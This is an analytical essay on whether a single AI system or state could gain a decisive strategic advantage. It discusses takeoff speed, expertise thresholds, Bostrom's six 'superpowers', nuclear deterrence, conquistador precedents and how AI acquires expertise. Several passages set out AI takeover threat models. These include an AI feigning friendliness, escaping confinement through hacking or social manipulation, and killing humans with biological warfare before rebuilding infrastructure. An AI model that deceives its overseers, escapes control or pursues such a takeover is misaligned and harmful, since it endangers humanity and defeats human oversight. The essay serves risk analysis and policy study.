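# How domain expertise shapes the feasibility of a decisive AI capability advantage

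## Decisive advantage and the argument from domains of expertise

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to take over the world. The holder might be a state, a company or an AI system. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), in which a project has such an advantage when its "technological and other advantages" are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination".

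The definition describes an ability, which the holder may never use. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo points out in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021) that the holder could be too cautious or too ethical to try, or could try and fail through bad luck. A successful attempt would create what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-making body strong enough to solve all the world's major coordination problems. In *Superintelligence 7* (2014), her reading group notes on Bostrom's book, Katja Grace adds the condition that a single actor must hold the power. All the copies of an AI program could together be worth more than the rest of humanity's work and still hold no decisive advantage if different owners ran them for different purposes.

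How large an advantage must be to be decisive depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today. Dominating the world may require a much larger advantage than destroying it, since a ruler might also have to withstand every later attack.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Writers call a takeoff hard if it is sudden, and soft if it is gradual and involves many actors. Thomas Larsen, in *thomas larsen's shortform*, lists takeoff speed among the widely used concepts he would like AI safety researchers to rely on less, because he finds it very unclear. *Soft-hard takeoff*, a short wiki note, separates two questions that the terms conflate: how fast AI improves once takeoff starts, and whether the world just before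 that point still looks like business as usual.

It is fairly easy to see how a hard takeoff could produce a decisive advantage, since one project advances rapidly before others can make much progress. People disagree about whether a soft takeoff could do the same. In Grace's notes, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that it was unlikely, because new technologies usually spread and a small group with a technical edge still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everybody else. This would make it equivalent to a ten-trillion-dollar effort, and Christiano added in the discussion that even this would be only a modest fraction of world output. Another participant thought he had overstated what was needed, because a project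 could overpower a well-chosen part of the world, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, without outproducing the whole world.

So the two of them disagreed about how big a lead has to be partly because they disagreed about what the lead is in.

The answer matters to states and companies that race one another, and just as much if an AI comes to act on its own goals. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2026) sorts expert opinion into three camps. The "dominance" camp expects the first actor to build superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses the best human minds in every field, to gain a decisive advantage and keep the AI under control. A government that believes this has a strong reason to hurry, and perhaps a reason to stop its rivals by force. The "extinction" camp expects AI to become about as powerful but thinks humans will lose control of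 it. The "replacement" camp rejects both predictions and expects AI to take over much human work without giving any single actor military technology that prevails over all others.

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Kokotajlo worried mainly that an AI with the wrong goals, inside the leading project, might take over the world. He did not expect a human group to do so. He also thought that a project with a well-behaved AI might have the same power and use it for something milder, such as helping the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised projects.

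### Ideas, domains, capabilities and thresholds

We need four more terms, which we can explain with an example. A town has two bakeries, and neither sells croissants. To make croissants, a baker repeatedly folds dough around butter so that it bakes into thin, separate layers.

A *capability* is something an actor can do in the world, such as breaking into computer networks, designing chips, or making good croissants every morning. Making croissants draws on several *domains of expertise*, fields with their own knowledge and skills: pastry, oven handling, and refrigeration. People make progress within a domain through *ideas*, such as keeping the butter about as firm as the dough or resting the dough in the cold between folds.

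The *capability threshold* is the amount of expertise at which a baker's croissants first come out well enough to sell. A baker who has mastered folding but knows nothing about temperature ends up with a greasy bun and butter all over the tray. Half the expertise may therefore earn nothing, and the same is true for a baker who makes perfect dough but doesn't know how to run the oven.

### The argument

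In his 2019 post, Kokotajlo assumed the softest takeoff people around him were discussing, one like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He put the chance at 30% or more that even this takeoff would allow a single project or AI to gain a decisive advantage. In the review, published on the discussion site LessWrong, he withdrew a key step because he had confused a lead measured in ideas with one measured in years. Both versions rest on a simple model in which projects discover ideas, hoard some and share the rest. In this model, all ideas are equally good and equally hard to find.

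A reader of the review asked in the comments what would happen if that were not so. The reader had in mind the "low hanging fruit hypothesis", on which the more advanced ideas in a domain take more time and effort to discover than the basic ones. The reader's reasoning has four premises:

1. A decisive advantage relies on an advantage in at least one capability.
2. Each capability depends on expertise in at least one domain.
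3. An actor needs a certain amount of that expertise before it has the capability.
4. Ideas cost more time and resources as the actor gets closer to the threshold.

Kokotajlo was counting ideas. Under these premises, it also matters which domains the ideas belong to and whether they carry anyone over a threshold, so being a hundred ideas ahead might mean a great deal or nothing at all.

The commenter drew a distinction from this that Kokotajlo's model could not represent. A *broad* advantage is a moderate lead in many capabilities at once, while a *tall* advantage is an overwhelming lead in one important capability. A bakery with slightly better bread, cakes and coffee and longer opening hours than its neighbour has a broad advantage. If the neighbour then becomes the only place in the region with croissants worth driving for, it has a tall one. Either bakery might put the other out of business,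 but in different ways, and the loser would have needed a different defence in each case.

The commenter also expected progress to come in jumps. Kokotajlo did not see why harder ideas should have that effect, and asked. The commenter replied with further assumptions and said two mattered most. The first is that capabilities grow in much the way that stocks of ideas do, and compete for the same resources. The second is that innovation is itself a capability, or several. An actor that puts everything into one overwhelming strength therefore gives up fast gains elsewhere, possibly including gains in its own ability to innovate.

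Kokotajlo restated the argument, and the commenter agreed with his version, in which every capability has its own easy ideas and nobody is pursuing all capabilities successfully at any given time. When somebody starts to succeed at a new capability, they use up the easy ideas quickly, so the capability improves in a burst and then levels off. The commenter could not imagine all actors ending up in the same place, or even all trying to get there, because they begin with different strengths and in different surroundings. Kokotajlo partly agreed, but he wondered whether these uneven leads might average out if taking over the world requires many capabilities.

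Whether anyone sees a burst depends on how far up the threshold lies, because the bursts come from easy ideas at the start and the premises put the hardest ideas just before the threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first idea about croissants takes a day to work out and each later idea takes twice as long as the one before. If good croissants need five ideas, the town gets them 31 days after somebody starts trying, and it looks like a jump. If they need ten, the work takes 1,023 days, including 512 for the tenth idea alone. The baker learns rapidly for the first month, then works for more than two and a half years before having good croissants to sell. The commenter did not say which case is typical.

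The same numbers illustrate another of the commenter's remarks, that the premises hardly change the basic intuition about a lead in time. A second bakery that starts a month late and learns at the same pace is a month behind at both the fifth idea and the tenth. But the time needed to work out one missing idea does change. A baker who has just worked out the fourth of five ideas needs 16 more days to work out the last, while one who has just worked out the ninth of ten needs 512.

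The commenter made two qualifications about AI. First, much of the unevenness disappears in a narrow comparison, such as one between Google, Facebook and Microsoft on deep learning alone, because similar companies are working on similar things. Second, turning an idea into a working capability is unusually cheap in software, which the commenter saw as the main reason AI is such a concern. But a strategic threat must eventually extend beyond software, to domains where this step is usually slower and more expensive.

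### Where the premises are open to dispute

A decisive advantage relies on some capability almost by definition, since taking over the world is something an actor does. The main disagreement is over how many capabilities it takes. If one is enough, a large lead in a single capability is dangerous, and the rest of the world has to watch every important capability separately. If it takes a dozen, a project could be far ahead in one of them without being a threat on that basis alone.

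A rival view is that size alone determines whether an actor gains a decisive advantage. Christiano's estimate leans toward this view, as does a suggestion in the comments on Kokotajlo's review that an AI with resources equal to more than half of the world's output could probably win by plain military force. The commenter meant this as an upper limit and expected that much less might be enough. If the view were true, an actor could come to dominate without being better than its rivals at anything in particular, and expertise would matter only insofar as it helped the actor grow.

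The claim that capabilities depend on domains of expertise is easier to challenge. *There are only four skills* draws on experience with the team that maintains the LessWrong website, whose members have moved between developing software and dealing with an overflowing toilet. It concludes that smart people can learn almost anything, and that general intelligence, followed by conscientiousness, explains most of the differences in performance across a wide range of tasks, with expertise explaining less. This is one employer's experience with its own staff, on tasks that other people already knew how to do, so it is weak evidence about discoveries that nobody has made yet. Still, if something similar holds for AI, this step of the argument fails. An AI with a large enough lead in general ability would be ahead in every capability at once, or soon would be, so it would matter little which domains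 it had mastered.

Expertise thresholds vary in steepness. A baker who has only some of the relevant knowledge may still make mediocre croissants that people will buy. If most strategic capabilities are like that, each addition to an actor's expertise brings a little more power, rivals can anticipate it, and a small lead in knowledge gives only a small lead in strength. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Grace quotes, worked in AI research for nine years and never saw a choice of overall design make a huge difference compared with other reasonable designs. Getting a lot of details right mattered more. This is some evidence for gradual progress, although Hanson had left the field twenty years before he wrote this, well before deep learning became dominant. If thresholds are steep instead, two actors with nearly the same knowledge could differ enormously in what they can do, at least until the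 second one catches up.

The growing difficulty of finding new ideas may not limit a leader's advantage if AI does the searching. People in the dominance camp, as Amadori and colleagues describe it, expect AI systems to take over most or all AI research. They think progress would then speed up and the gap between the leader and everyone else could only grow. In the commenter's terms, this is a tall advantage in innovation, which the leader can then use to develop other capabilities. Ideas near a threshold might still be harder to find than earlier ones, but the leader would find them faster than its rivals.

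If ideas did not become any harder to find, progress towards a threshold would be quick and give little warning. That would not obviously favour the leader, because a rival who lacked the last few ideas could find them easily too. The leader's advantage would depend heavily on whether its competitors had research AI nearly as good as its own.

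## Which capabilities a decisive advantage requires

The first premise is not much use until we specify which capabilities a decisive advantage relies on and how good an actor has to be at them. Bostrom drew up the best-known list of candidate capabilities, for AI systems that might be very good at some things and poor at others.

### Bostrom's six superpowers

*Superintelligence 8*, the next instalment of Katja Grace's notes on his book, summarises the list. Bostrom thought six "superpowers" might matter most to an AI that wanted to take control of the world:

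- *Intelligence amplification* lets the AI make itself more intelligent.
- *Strategizing* lets it reach distant goals and overcome opposition.
- *Social manipulation* wins it supporters, steers what people decide, and may persuade them to release it from their control.
- *Hacking* gets it computers, money and infrastructure by theft, and is another way out of human control.
- *Technology research* gives it weapons, surveillance and transport into space.
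- *Economic productivity* earns the money to pay for a takeover.

Bostrom counts an AI's skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds what the rest of civilisation combined can do in that area. An AI that hacks better than any single government doesn't qualify if the world's security experts, working together, could match it.

In Bostrom's takeover scenario, the AI first comes to do most of the work of improving itself, and perhaps acquires whichever superpowers it still lacks. It then secretly makes a long-term plan, pretends to be friendly and, if necessary, escapes confinement. Finally it acts openly, perhaps killing humans at the start so that nobody can resist.

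Several of the powers overlap. Hacking and economic productivity are both ways to make money, and hacking and social manipulation are both ways to escape confinement. An AI could presumably manage without one or two of the powers, so the list describes routes to a takeover more than requirements for one. But every route requires some way to get resources and to deal with people who object.

Money alone may not give an AI a decisive advantage. One commenter on Katja Grace's notes feared that an AI superhuman only at trading shares could collect trillions of dollars and spend them on research into more general AI. Another replied that the world would close the stock markets, or make buyers turn up in person and sign on paper, before it let one trader become that dominant. Christiano had made a similar point a week earlier, in the discussion under Grace's previous notes. He thought other people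 were much more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets by force than to let the firm take theirs. On this view, wealth gives an actor power only while others respect its property, and a very rich AI would need some further capability to make them do so.

Bostrom also describes a much lower threshold for an actor that is patient, careful and united and has no opponents. He argues that human intelligence would already be enough for such an actor to eventually take over much of the reachable universe. Most of the capability in his list of superpowers is therefore needed to overcome opponents.

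The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom Grace quotes, doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring a similarly large gain in power. Bostrom argued that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans their spectacular power over the physical world. Davis points out that a much larger increase came before humans appeared and had no such effect. Bostrom compares a superintelligence's relation to humans with a human's relation to a mouse, and Davis asks whether it might instead be like an elephant's relation to a mouse.

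### How good is good enough

In *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (2016), the AI risk researcher Kaj Sotala asks which skills an AI needs to master for a decisive advantage, and at what level relative to humans. People who expect a hard takeoff can skip this question because they assume the AI will be vastly better than humans at everything. Without that assumption, the AI needs some form of attack that is better than humanity's defence against it, but it may be mediocre at much else.

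Sotala describes an AI that can overwhelm the world's defences with biological warfare but has only moderate skills in logistics and production. It devastates human society, then takes over abandoned facilities and builds its own infrastructure with the help of factories it bought legally. Because it excels in only one area, this AI would fail most of Bostrom's tests.

The size of the edge needed depends on whether attacking is easier than defending. Sotala quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier, who thinks it often is, because attackers adopt new technology sooner and need to succeed only once. If that is right, a small edge in the right field might be enough. But Schneier also observes that society has mostly won so far, because attackers could not do enough damage to bring down the underlying social system. He is unsure whether this will continue as technology advances.

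In a later book chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, Sotala calls the abilities that matter *crucial capabilities*. He concentrates on social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare, and assumes there are others. An AI could acquire them at any point between today's narrow systems and full superintelligence. Sotala argues that an AI only has to lead in these capabilities, in reply to people who dismiss superintelligence on the grounds that intelligence has many dimensions and no machine will lead in all of them.

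A decisive advantage sometimes doesn't require a lead in any capability. A person of ordinary intelligence could start a third world war if they had the authority to launch a nuclear power's arsenal. This case is awkward for the argument's second premise, because the capability comes from holding an office and the expertise belongs to other people.

Sotala also defines a lower threshold, a *major strategic advantage*, which is "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society". A catastrophe here means serious damage worldwide and at least ten million deaths. He adds this threshold because an AI that destroyed both civilisation and itself would not end up dominating anything, and so would never have had a decisive strategic advantage. An AI might well act with only a major advantage, for instance if it expects a rival AI to move first and waiting for better odds could leave it with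 no chance at all.

Both thresholds change over time. Better vaccines or more secure software raise them, and neglecting such defenses lowers them. They also depend on what the actor wants. An AI that cares only about calculating the digits of pi can accept the destruction of humanity if that lets it continue without interference. An AI that wants the people now alive to be happy needs a less harmful method, which probably takes more skill.

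States have the same problem. Mateusz, a researcher at the think tank Convergence Analysis, points out that the United States was far more powerful than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still did not get the governments it wanted. His most extreme example is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose inhabitants number between tens and hundreds and use stone-age tools. They have met attempts at contact with violence. An industrial country could kill them all, but it has no morally acceptable way to impose its will on them. Mateusz concedes that outsiders also have little to gain there, so nobody has tried very hard. Still, the example shows that an actor needs much more capability to make people obey than to defeat them.

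An attacking AI also has to survive the effects of its attack. If it runs on electricity from power stations that humans operate, killing the operators would cut off its own power unless it can run the stations itself or build new ones. Sotala concludes that an AI needs both offensive capabilities and whatever it needs to rebuild. The exception is an AI that expects humans to shut it down anyway, which might attack without knowing whether it could rebuild.

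The pairing is easier if the AI can aim its attacks narrowly. States generally avoid engineered pandemics because the disease could spread back to their own people. An AI has no body to infect, but it shares a power grid and an economy with its victims, so damaging these would hurt it too. Vadim Kosoy, commenting on Sotala's post, expected this shared dependence to protect people less as more infrastructure runs without them, because an AI could then survive more easily on its own and would have more machines to attack.

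Destructive power may be enough for a major strategic advantage, but a decisive advantage also requires production, which is slow, physical and spread over many domains.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union built its own bomb in 1949. It is hard to think of a larger advantage, but this one did not lead to world domination. People still disagree about whether the Americans lacked the capability or the will.

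Commenters in Grace's reading group disagreed about whether the atomic bomb could have let the United States dominate the world. They are not historians, and their claims about what could have happened in the 1940s can't be tested, so their exchange is most useful as a list of what the bomb did not provide. One thought the United States could have attacked Soviet cities with the few bombs it had in the first year, built more while the Soviet Union was in disarray, and ended up dominating the world.

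Another commenter found this unlikely. There were no intercontinental missiles, so aircraft would have had to carry the bombs, and the Soviet Union had a good air force and good anti-aircraft defences. It had already recovered from losing much of its territory and army and most of its manufacturing to Germany between 1941 and 1942. Losing a few more cities might simply have given Stalin, who did not care about casualties, a reason to overrun the rest of Europe. A third commenter added that the Americans would have found it very hard to keep their domination once they had it.

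If the sceptics are right, the United States had an overwhelming lead in designing bombs but no comparable lead in mass-producing them, delivering them, or holding territory against the Red Army. Knowledge of nuclear physics did little to help with delivery or holding territory. The monopoly was also most secure at the beginning, when the United States had hardly any bombs to use. By the time its arsenal had grown, the Soviet Union was close to having its own bomb.

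The opposing view is that the Americans had a real advantage and chose not to use it. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* argues that they could have made themselves an unchallengeable world government. It reports that people at the time seriously discussed building up the arsenal, threatening to use it, and carrying out the threat if necessary. According to a 2020 blog summary of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom also thought the United States had a decisive strategic advantage, but that the moral, economic, political and human costs of using it were too high.

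Sam Winter-Levy, who studies AI and national security at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gave a similar account of the motives on the 80,000 Hours podcast. American leaders thought the public would not tolerate an unprovoked nuclear attack, and they did not want to start another war or look like the aggressor. They did try to centralize control peacefully by proposing the Baruch Plan, which would have put an international agency in charge of nuclear technology. The Soviet Union refused because it expected the other members to outvote it.

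A decisive advantage is an ability, so one may have existed even though nobody used it. The sceptics' case looks strongest for the first year or so and probably weakens for later years, when there were more bombs. American reluctance is also a poor guide to what an AI would do. One commenter imagined a gamble with a 50% chance of global hegemony and a 50% chance of destruction. The United States would probably have declined it, but an AI that was indifferent to risk and had the whole long-term future to win might accept.

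### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Kokotajlo's *Cortes, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* describes three early sixteenth-century campaigns whose leaders had a much smaller advantage than a nuclear monopoly but achieved much more. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about a thousandth as many troops as the Aztec capital could field, and conquered the Aztec empire. Francisco Pizarro conquered the Incas after kidnapping their emperor. By 1513, Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand European soldiers, had carried out a plan to seize the strategic ports of the Indian Ocean so that Portugal could shut others out of the ocean's trade.

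Kokotajlo argued against the idea that an actor needs more power than the rest of the world combined to take over. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he called the model of military conflict behind that idea simplistic.

Kokotajlo himself attributes the conquests to better technology and to strategic and diplomatic cunning, which he thinks the conquerors owed to experience. The Europeans' technology was not overwhelmingly better. Their armoured soldiers could still die, their gunpowder was limited, and Afonso's opponents were close to his own technological level. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors would have taken Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it and gone home. They would have known the country far better than the Spaniards did, but they would have lacked the conquerors' cunning. Pizarro could study what Cortés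 had done, and the Portuguese had spent more than a century capturing ports and building forts around Africa.

The conquerors combined what Bostrom calls technology, strategizing and social manipulation, but they did not come close to surpassing the rest of civilisation in any of the three. If Kokotajlo is right, Bostrom's threshold is much too high.

One objection is that the Spaniards did not win with only a few hundred men, because local rebels joined them in large numbers. By one count, native allies made up 98% of Cortés's army. Kokotajlo accepts this and thinks it helps his case. An AI takeover might look like a world war between human factions, one of which takes its strategy from the AI, and when the fighting stops the AI is somehow in charge. This is a fair reply, but it depends almost entirely on a single capability. The Spaniards had to persuade people to lend them an army and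 then keep those people obedient after the victory, when many allies discovered that they had misjudged what they would gain.

Others object that disease mostly explains the conquests, since smallpox and other infections from Europe killed huge numbers of people who had no immunity. Kokotajlo answered that disease played no part in Afonso's success. In the Americas, he argued, it could hardly have reduced the empires' strength by more than 90%, which would still leave the Spaniards facing enormous odds. A critic replied that a society that loses 90% of its people has no working chain of command, and may have lost far more than 90% of its strength. The critic's argument seems stronger, because Kokotajlo himself holds that numbers matter less than coordination and cunning, which makes it awkward for him to measure the damage in numbers. For a time he restricted his conclusion to periods of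 chaos and disruption, but he dropped the restriction after reading three long history books, which he says supported his original claims.

Readers also dispute how modest the technology was. Some thought Kokotajlo had underrated horses, since European infantry had needed centuries to learn how to stop a heavy cavalry charge, and the Incas did not have that long. Another gave more of the credit for Afonso's success to Portuguese sailing technology. If they are right, the conquests owed more to large advantages in one or two areas and less to a broad advantage across many.

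The conquerors took only regions of the world, and they surprised people who had never dealt with anyone like them. Japan in the 1850s faced Western powers whose technological lead may have been as large as the conquerors'. It modernised its army and economy and kept its independence, which one commenter attributed to its leaders being no worse at diplomacy and strategy than the foreigners. An AI project that rivals have been watching for years might meet a response more like Japan's than Mexico's.

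### The objection from nuclear deterrence

None of those conquerors faced an opponent who could still destroy the conqueror's home cities after losing the war. Several states can do this today because they have a *second-strike capability*, meaning that enough of their nuclear weapons would survive an attack for them to retaliate with devastating force.

Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argue that other advantages give a country little leverage against such a state. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times the economic weight of North Korea. Yet these advantages don't let them dictate terms on matters their adversaries really care about. These cases suggest that economic productivity would not produce a decisive advantage by itself.

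To remove the threat of nuclear retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy a rival's weapons, prevent its leaders from ordering a launch, or intercept the missiles. Each task breaks down into problems that have little in common. Finding submarines is a problem of physics and oceanography, and a single one that escapes may carry as many as 200 warheads. Finding mobile launchers requires sorting through images and intelligence, which suits AI well, but the defender can respond with decoys and netting. Some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, so knowing where they are does not help much. Even cutting off the leadership might not prevent a launch, because British submarines carry sealed instructions to follow if Britain no longer exists. The United States is discussing a missile defence system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

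The attacker has to succeed at all of this at nearly the same moment, without a realistic test beforehand. A large advantage in finding submarines is therefore of little use by itself. The defender doesn't need equally good AI, because many countermeasures are cheap and simple. AI may even help the side that is hiding. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* reports analyst Edward Geist's view that AI could make military deception more effective and so help deterrence to hold.

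How close to perfect the attack must be is partly a political question. Most academic theorists think that destroying 90% of an arsenal achieves nothing useful, because the remaining 10% would still devastate the attacker. American policymakers have long assumed that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. Lalwani doubts that a president would act even on much better odds. If an AI system reported with complete certainty where all of China's weapons were, the president would have to trust that report.

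*Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) concludes that the winner of the AI race will not rule the world if deterrence survives. The winner might win proxy wars at will, since its rivals would not risk their own destruction over other countries' territory, but they could still defend their own, so its advantage would be enormous but not decisive. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that superintelligence can give a state a decisive military advantage only if it undermines nuclear deterrents. The leap in capability must also be extremely fast, the paper adds, because rivals could otherwise keep up or intervene.

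People who expect a decisive advantage generally accept the condition and think superintelligence would meet it. Goldstein and Salib cite Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who predicts that such systems will use new sensors to find nuclear weapons and billions of tiny drones to disable them. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* calls the overthrow of mutual deterrence "a high bar", but says AI-enabled "superweapons" might clear it. These forecasts concern inventions that do not exist, so they are hard to assess. Goldstein and Salib warn that people often underrate AI, and almost as often assume it can do anything.

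IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* offers a reply that does not depend on any particular weapon. Like the dominance camp, it starts from a lead that automated AI research keeps widening. The leader uses that lead to interfere with its rivals' AI projects, then builds economic, industrial and eventually military advantages, so intelligence amplification gives it the other superpowers.

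*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) gives the most concrete reply. It lists six requirements for a disarming strike, much like those above, and argues that they have protected deterrence because they are expensive to meet, not because they are impossible. Suppose that a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. The defender must then spend ten times as much as the attacker. If AI makes interceptors cheap for one side only, that side can afford to outbuild the other, and it can pay for several such projects at once. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of military hardware by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s.

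Pimpale's own figures suggest that a tenfold cost reduction will be difficult. Research and development makes up 28–48% of spending at the two American launch companies he examines, and overheads such as legal and finance work another 21–22%. If AI did all of that for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach ten, it would also have to cut spending on production and materials by between two-thirds and four-fifths. Pimpale does give a reason to expect some of this saving. An instrument that satellites use to work out their orientation can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost a few thousand, because the price mostly covers research and testing. But even a tenfold reduction would only bring his $10 million interceptor down to the price of the missile. In his example of a winning ratio, interceptors cost $100,000, which would require a hundredfold reduction.

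Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that a very fast takeoff could change their conclusion. For them, the key question is whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than other states adapt. Rivals would notice an ocean full of new sensors but might not notice that an adversary had become much better at analysing data it already had. Even so, Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect testing, military doctrine and political hesitation to slow whoever is ahead.

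The points above apply to states, which care about losing their cities. An AI acting on its own goals might not care about any city, although it would presumably care about its power supply and computers. Mateusz thinks an AI could be able to take over or wreck civilisation but unable to reliably shift the world order in one country's favour, especially without doing more moral harm than that country would accept. If so, a government racing for dominance may need more capabilities than an AI would need to take over from it.

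## What expertise in a domain is and how an AI acquires it

The second premise is that the capabilities needed for a decisive advantage, whether one or many, come from expertise in particular domains. How quickly an AI could build up an advantage therefore depends partly on how it becomes an expert. Sotala examined this in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017). AI research had no precise theory of how to acquire a skill, so he started from what psychologists know about human experts.

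### What an expert has that a novice lacks

Sotala draws on psychologists who think of expertise as a large stock of *mental representations*, structures in the mind that stand for whatever a person is thinking about. The 2016 draft of his paper gives an example from the expertise researcher Anders Ericsson. When somebody mentions the Mona Lisa, many people see the painting in their mind, but only some could describe her eyebrows and the landscape behind her. Experts have similarly detailed representations of situations in their own field, so they can tell what a situation means, what will probably happen next and what to do. Novices have to reason their way to an answer, and often do badly because they don't know which facts matter.

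By one estimate cited in Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), a chess master recognises 50,000 to 100,000 patterns on sight, and strong players need about ten years of serious play to learn them.

Gary Klein, the second of those two psychologists, worked out how experts use their stock by studying the commanders of fire crews. Most commanders considered only one option, though Klein and his colleagues had expected them to compare two when under time pressure. In Klein's model of *recognition-primed decisions*, the commander recognises a fire as a familiar type, such as a garage fire, which brings a typical response to mind. The commander then imagines carrying out that response. If it seems to work, the crew does it. If it has a flaw, the commander adjusts it or moves on to the next most plausible response.

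In one of Klein's cases, which Sotala retells, a lieutenant's crew sprayed water on what looked like an ordinary kitchen fire in a one-storey house. The water had little effect, and the room was oddly quiet and far hotter than it should have been. The lieutenant didn't know what was wrong, but he ordered everybody out, and the floor collapsed as soon as they had left. The main fire was in a basement he didn't know existed. He first attributed his decision to extrasensory perception. Klein explains it by the lieutenant's detailed knowledge of how kitchen fires behave, since this one was behaving differently in several ways at once.

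This supports the second premise. A brilliant person who had never attended a fire would have had no expectations for this one to violate. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler also distinguish expertise, which comes from training and experience, from intelligence, which is the ability to reason.

### Why some domains produce no experts

Practice builds expertise only if the learner gets feedback. Someone who repeats a drill without finding out how it went may repeat the same mistakes. In some professions, people with decades of experience are therefore hardly better than beginners.

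Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, traced differences in how well experts perform to their professions' tasks. Weather forecasters, livestock judges, test pilots, chess masters, mathematicians and accountants perform well, while clinical psychologists, court judges, parole officers, stockbrokers and intelligence analysts perform badly. A weather forecaster makes the same kind of prediction every day and soon learns whether it was right. An intelligence analyst may face a new kind of problem each time, with no objective way to analyse it, and may never learn the answer.

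Daniel Kahneman was known for documenting errors of judgement, and Gary Klein for admiring experts, but when they set out to write about their disagreements they found that they mostly agreed. They concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The domain must have high *validity*, meaning that identifiable cues have stable relationships with what happens next or with the results of possible actions. The expert must also have had a good opportunity to learn these relationships, through long practice with quick and unambiguous feedback.

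A domain can meet the first condition and still involve a lot of luck. Kahneman and Klein count poker and warfare as highly valid because the best moves reliably improve the chances of winning. They rate the validity of long-term political forecasting at roughly zero. The psychologist Philip Tetlock followed experts' long-term forecasts for 15 years and found them no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein called the task "simply impossible" because of the world's complexity.

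Feedback can also mislead. An early twentieth-century physician often had a feeling that certain patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid, and he checked by feeling their tongues. He did not wash his hands between patients, so he infected them, and their illness seemed to confirm his intuition.

Domains in this sense are often narrower than professions. Nurses, physicians and auditors appear on both of Shanteau's lists because they are experts at some of their tasks and not at others. An auditor may be excellent at checking unpaid invoices but poor at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein think this is typical of professionals. A single strategic capability may therefore rest on many small domains that an actor has to master separately.

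If AI learns in a similar way, these conditions suggest which of Bostrom's superpowers it would acquire first. An attempt to break into a computer works or fails within minutes. Persuasion gives feedback in every conversation, although people do not always reveal what convinced them. A 20-year plan gives almost no feedback until it is too late to use it. War is a valid environment, but wars are rare, so generals get far less practice than professional poker players. We should therefore expect an AI to become an expert at hacking long before long-range strategy.

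But a domain's validity can change. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists developed better theories. Sotala suggests that AI could also find cues in domains that seem unpredictable to people. His example is predicting individual behaviour. Simple statistical tools could already describe people's personalities from their Facebook "likes" slightly more accurately than their friends could.

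Much older evidence supports this but also suggests a limit. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies that compared human judgements with mechanical ones, mostly in psychology and medicine. The mechanical method was better in 63 studies, the humans were better in 8, and the other 65 showed no real difference. Formulas do well when cues are weak because they detect faint regularities and apply them consistently. The formulas were still often wrong, though less often than the people. In such a domain, an AI may well beat every human expert without being very accurate.

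### Learning from records

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard objected to forecasts of very rapid AI progress on the grounds that knowledge requires interaction with the world. That interaction takes time, so an AI could not become an expert at everything over a weekend, however fast it thinks.

Sotala agrees that expertise needs feedback but argues that the feedback doesn't have to come from live experience. Chess players spend more time studying published games than playing opponents. They try to predict a grandmaster's next move, then check their answer. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned from records of human games and by playing against itself. An AI can study a huge number of games in parallel, while a person can study only one at a time. In the 2016 draft, Sotala estimated that the versions of AlphaGo had trained for perhaps a year in total,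 while Lee had been a professional since 1995.

Chess and Go are easy for an AI to learn because a computer can simulate them perfectly. An AI that simulates a conversation learns only what its current model of people already contains, and needs outside data to find out whether the model is right. Sotala argues that the internet provides this data, because it holds an enormous record of people talking to each other, and an AI can test its predictions against that record without talking to anybody. He thinks an AI could also study software security and mathematics from existing material.

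He makes an exception for domains such as physics, which would probably need new experiments. He adds that an AI might not have to wait for those experiments, because it could concentrate on the domains it can master fastest and perhaps gain enough capability from them. That would help an AI whose plan needs only hacking and persuasion, but it would be little help in finding submarines or running factories.

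Records can also be incomplete, even when they are plentiful. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a newborn intensive care unit who could tell a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive. At first they could not explain how. Researchers asked them about specific incidents and identified a range of cues, some of which had never appeared in the medical or nursing literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. An AI that had read everything in print would have missed the unpublished cues and might have applied the adult signs to babies.

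So a record can replace experience only if it contains both the cue and the outcome. Records of chess games contain both, as do most conversations, at least written ones. The nurses' patients had charts, but apparently nobody had written down the cues the nurses noticed. Hibbard's objection is therefore strong in some domains and nearly irrelevant in others.

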